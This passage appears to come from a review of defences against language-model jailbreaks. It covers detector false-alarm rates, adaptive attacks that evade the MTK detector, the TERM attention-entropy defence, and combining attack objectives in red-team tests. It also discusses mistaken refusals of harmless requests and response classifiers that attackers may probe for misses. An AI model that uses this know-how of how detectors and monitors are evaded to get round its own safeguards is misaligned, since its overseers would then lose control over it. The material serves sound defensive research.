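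A false-alarm rate of 5% is also a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector that catches 95% of them flags 95 jailbreaks and 4,995 harmless prompts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A developer could send flagged prompts for a closer check instead of refusing them all.

In adaptive tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. MTK still caught 76% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. They estimate that 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna jailbroke the model and escaped detection, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for four older detectors. They calculated these estimates by multiplying the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate, which is accurate only if the detector misses successful and unsuccessful prompts equally often.

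None of these tests used an untargeted gradient-based attack. The main comparison covered ten jailbreak methods, including GCG, and the adaptive attack kept the fixed affirmative opening as its target. An attack without that target might be easier or harder to detect. MTK also did well on two vision-language models, with average AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92, but the test images mostly contained written text or generated pictures rather than optimised patterns.

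### Attention entropy during a response

Prompt detectors run before the model answers, whereas Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, monitor the model while it writes. They use attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the model's current computation. Attention entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the weight and high when the weight is spread widely. Attention entropy differs from the first-token entropy that Beyer and colleagues maximise, which measures uncertainty about the next word.

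TERM first measures the attention entropy while the model reads the prompt and uses this as a baseline. During the response, it checks whether entropy has risen above the baseline by more than a set margin. It combines recent readings into a signal C between 0 and 1, so a lasting rise has more effect than a brief one. The signal then scales the update that one layer makes to the activations:

new update = ω × original update, where ω = 1 − βC and is never less than −1

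The number β sets how strongly the defence reacts. If β is 2, a signal of 0.1 leaves 80% of the update, a signal of 0.5 removes it, and a signal of 0.75 reverses it at half strength. A harmless response can also cause a lasting rise in entropy, so the defence may interfere with ordinary answers.

Dang and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. They report average defence rates of 97.0% and 98.4% on two of their three main models, and fewer mistaken refusals on all three than with the other defences they compared.

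The paper calls the method "target-free" because it doesn't push activations in a direction chosen beforehand, not because it deals with attacks that lack a target string. A high average over several kinds of jailbreak doesn't show how the defence would fare against an attack that optimised the harm of the defended model's own responses.

### Several objectives and separate checks

Developers can make their tests less dependent on one opening by running several attacks and counting a request as broken if any of them succeeds. The attacks could include the standard opening, openings chosen for the model, the expected-harm objective and the entropy objective. Even a weaker attack can break requests that a stronger one misses. Against circuit breakers at 50 samples, the affirmative opening succeeded on 11% of requests and the entropy objective on 7%. The combined rate could be anywhere from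 11% to 18%, depending on how many requests both attacks broke.

Training would also benefit from using several objectives, since the unsafe responses they find would cover more of the ways a model can begin a harmful answer than responses with the standard opening alone. Developers could reserve one objective for testing, to see whether the defence works on attacks it wasn't built for. They should also test many responses per request, since the Llama 2 defence looked strong only when each request got a single response.

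Checks outside the model add protection when its own refusals fail. A classifier that reads the finished response can catch harmful content however the response begins, as well as harm that no single user message reveals. Sheta and colleagues caution that this check may come too late if a user has already seen the text or a model with tool access has already acted on it. Developers therefore have reason to check both the prompt and the response, and to hold back text and actions until the response has been checked.

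A separate check helps more when it fails in different cases from the model. If an attack produces an unsafe response in 10% of attempts and a classifier misses 20% of those responses, 2% of attempts succeed. But an attacker who can query the classifier may look for responses it misses, so the developer has to attack the model and its checks together. A response check may be especially useful against attacks guided by a scoring model, because these attacks favour responses that a classifier recognises as unsafe.
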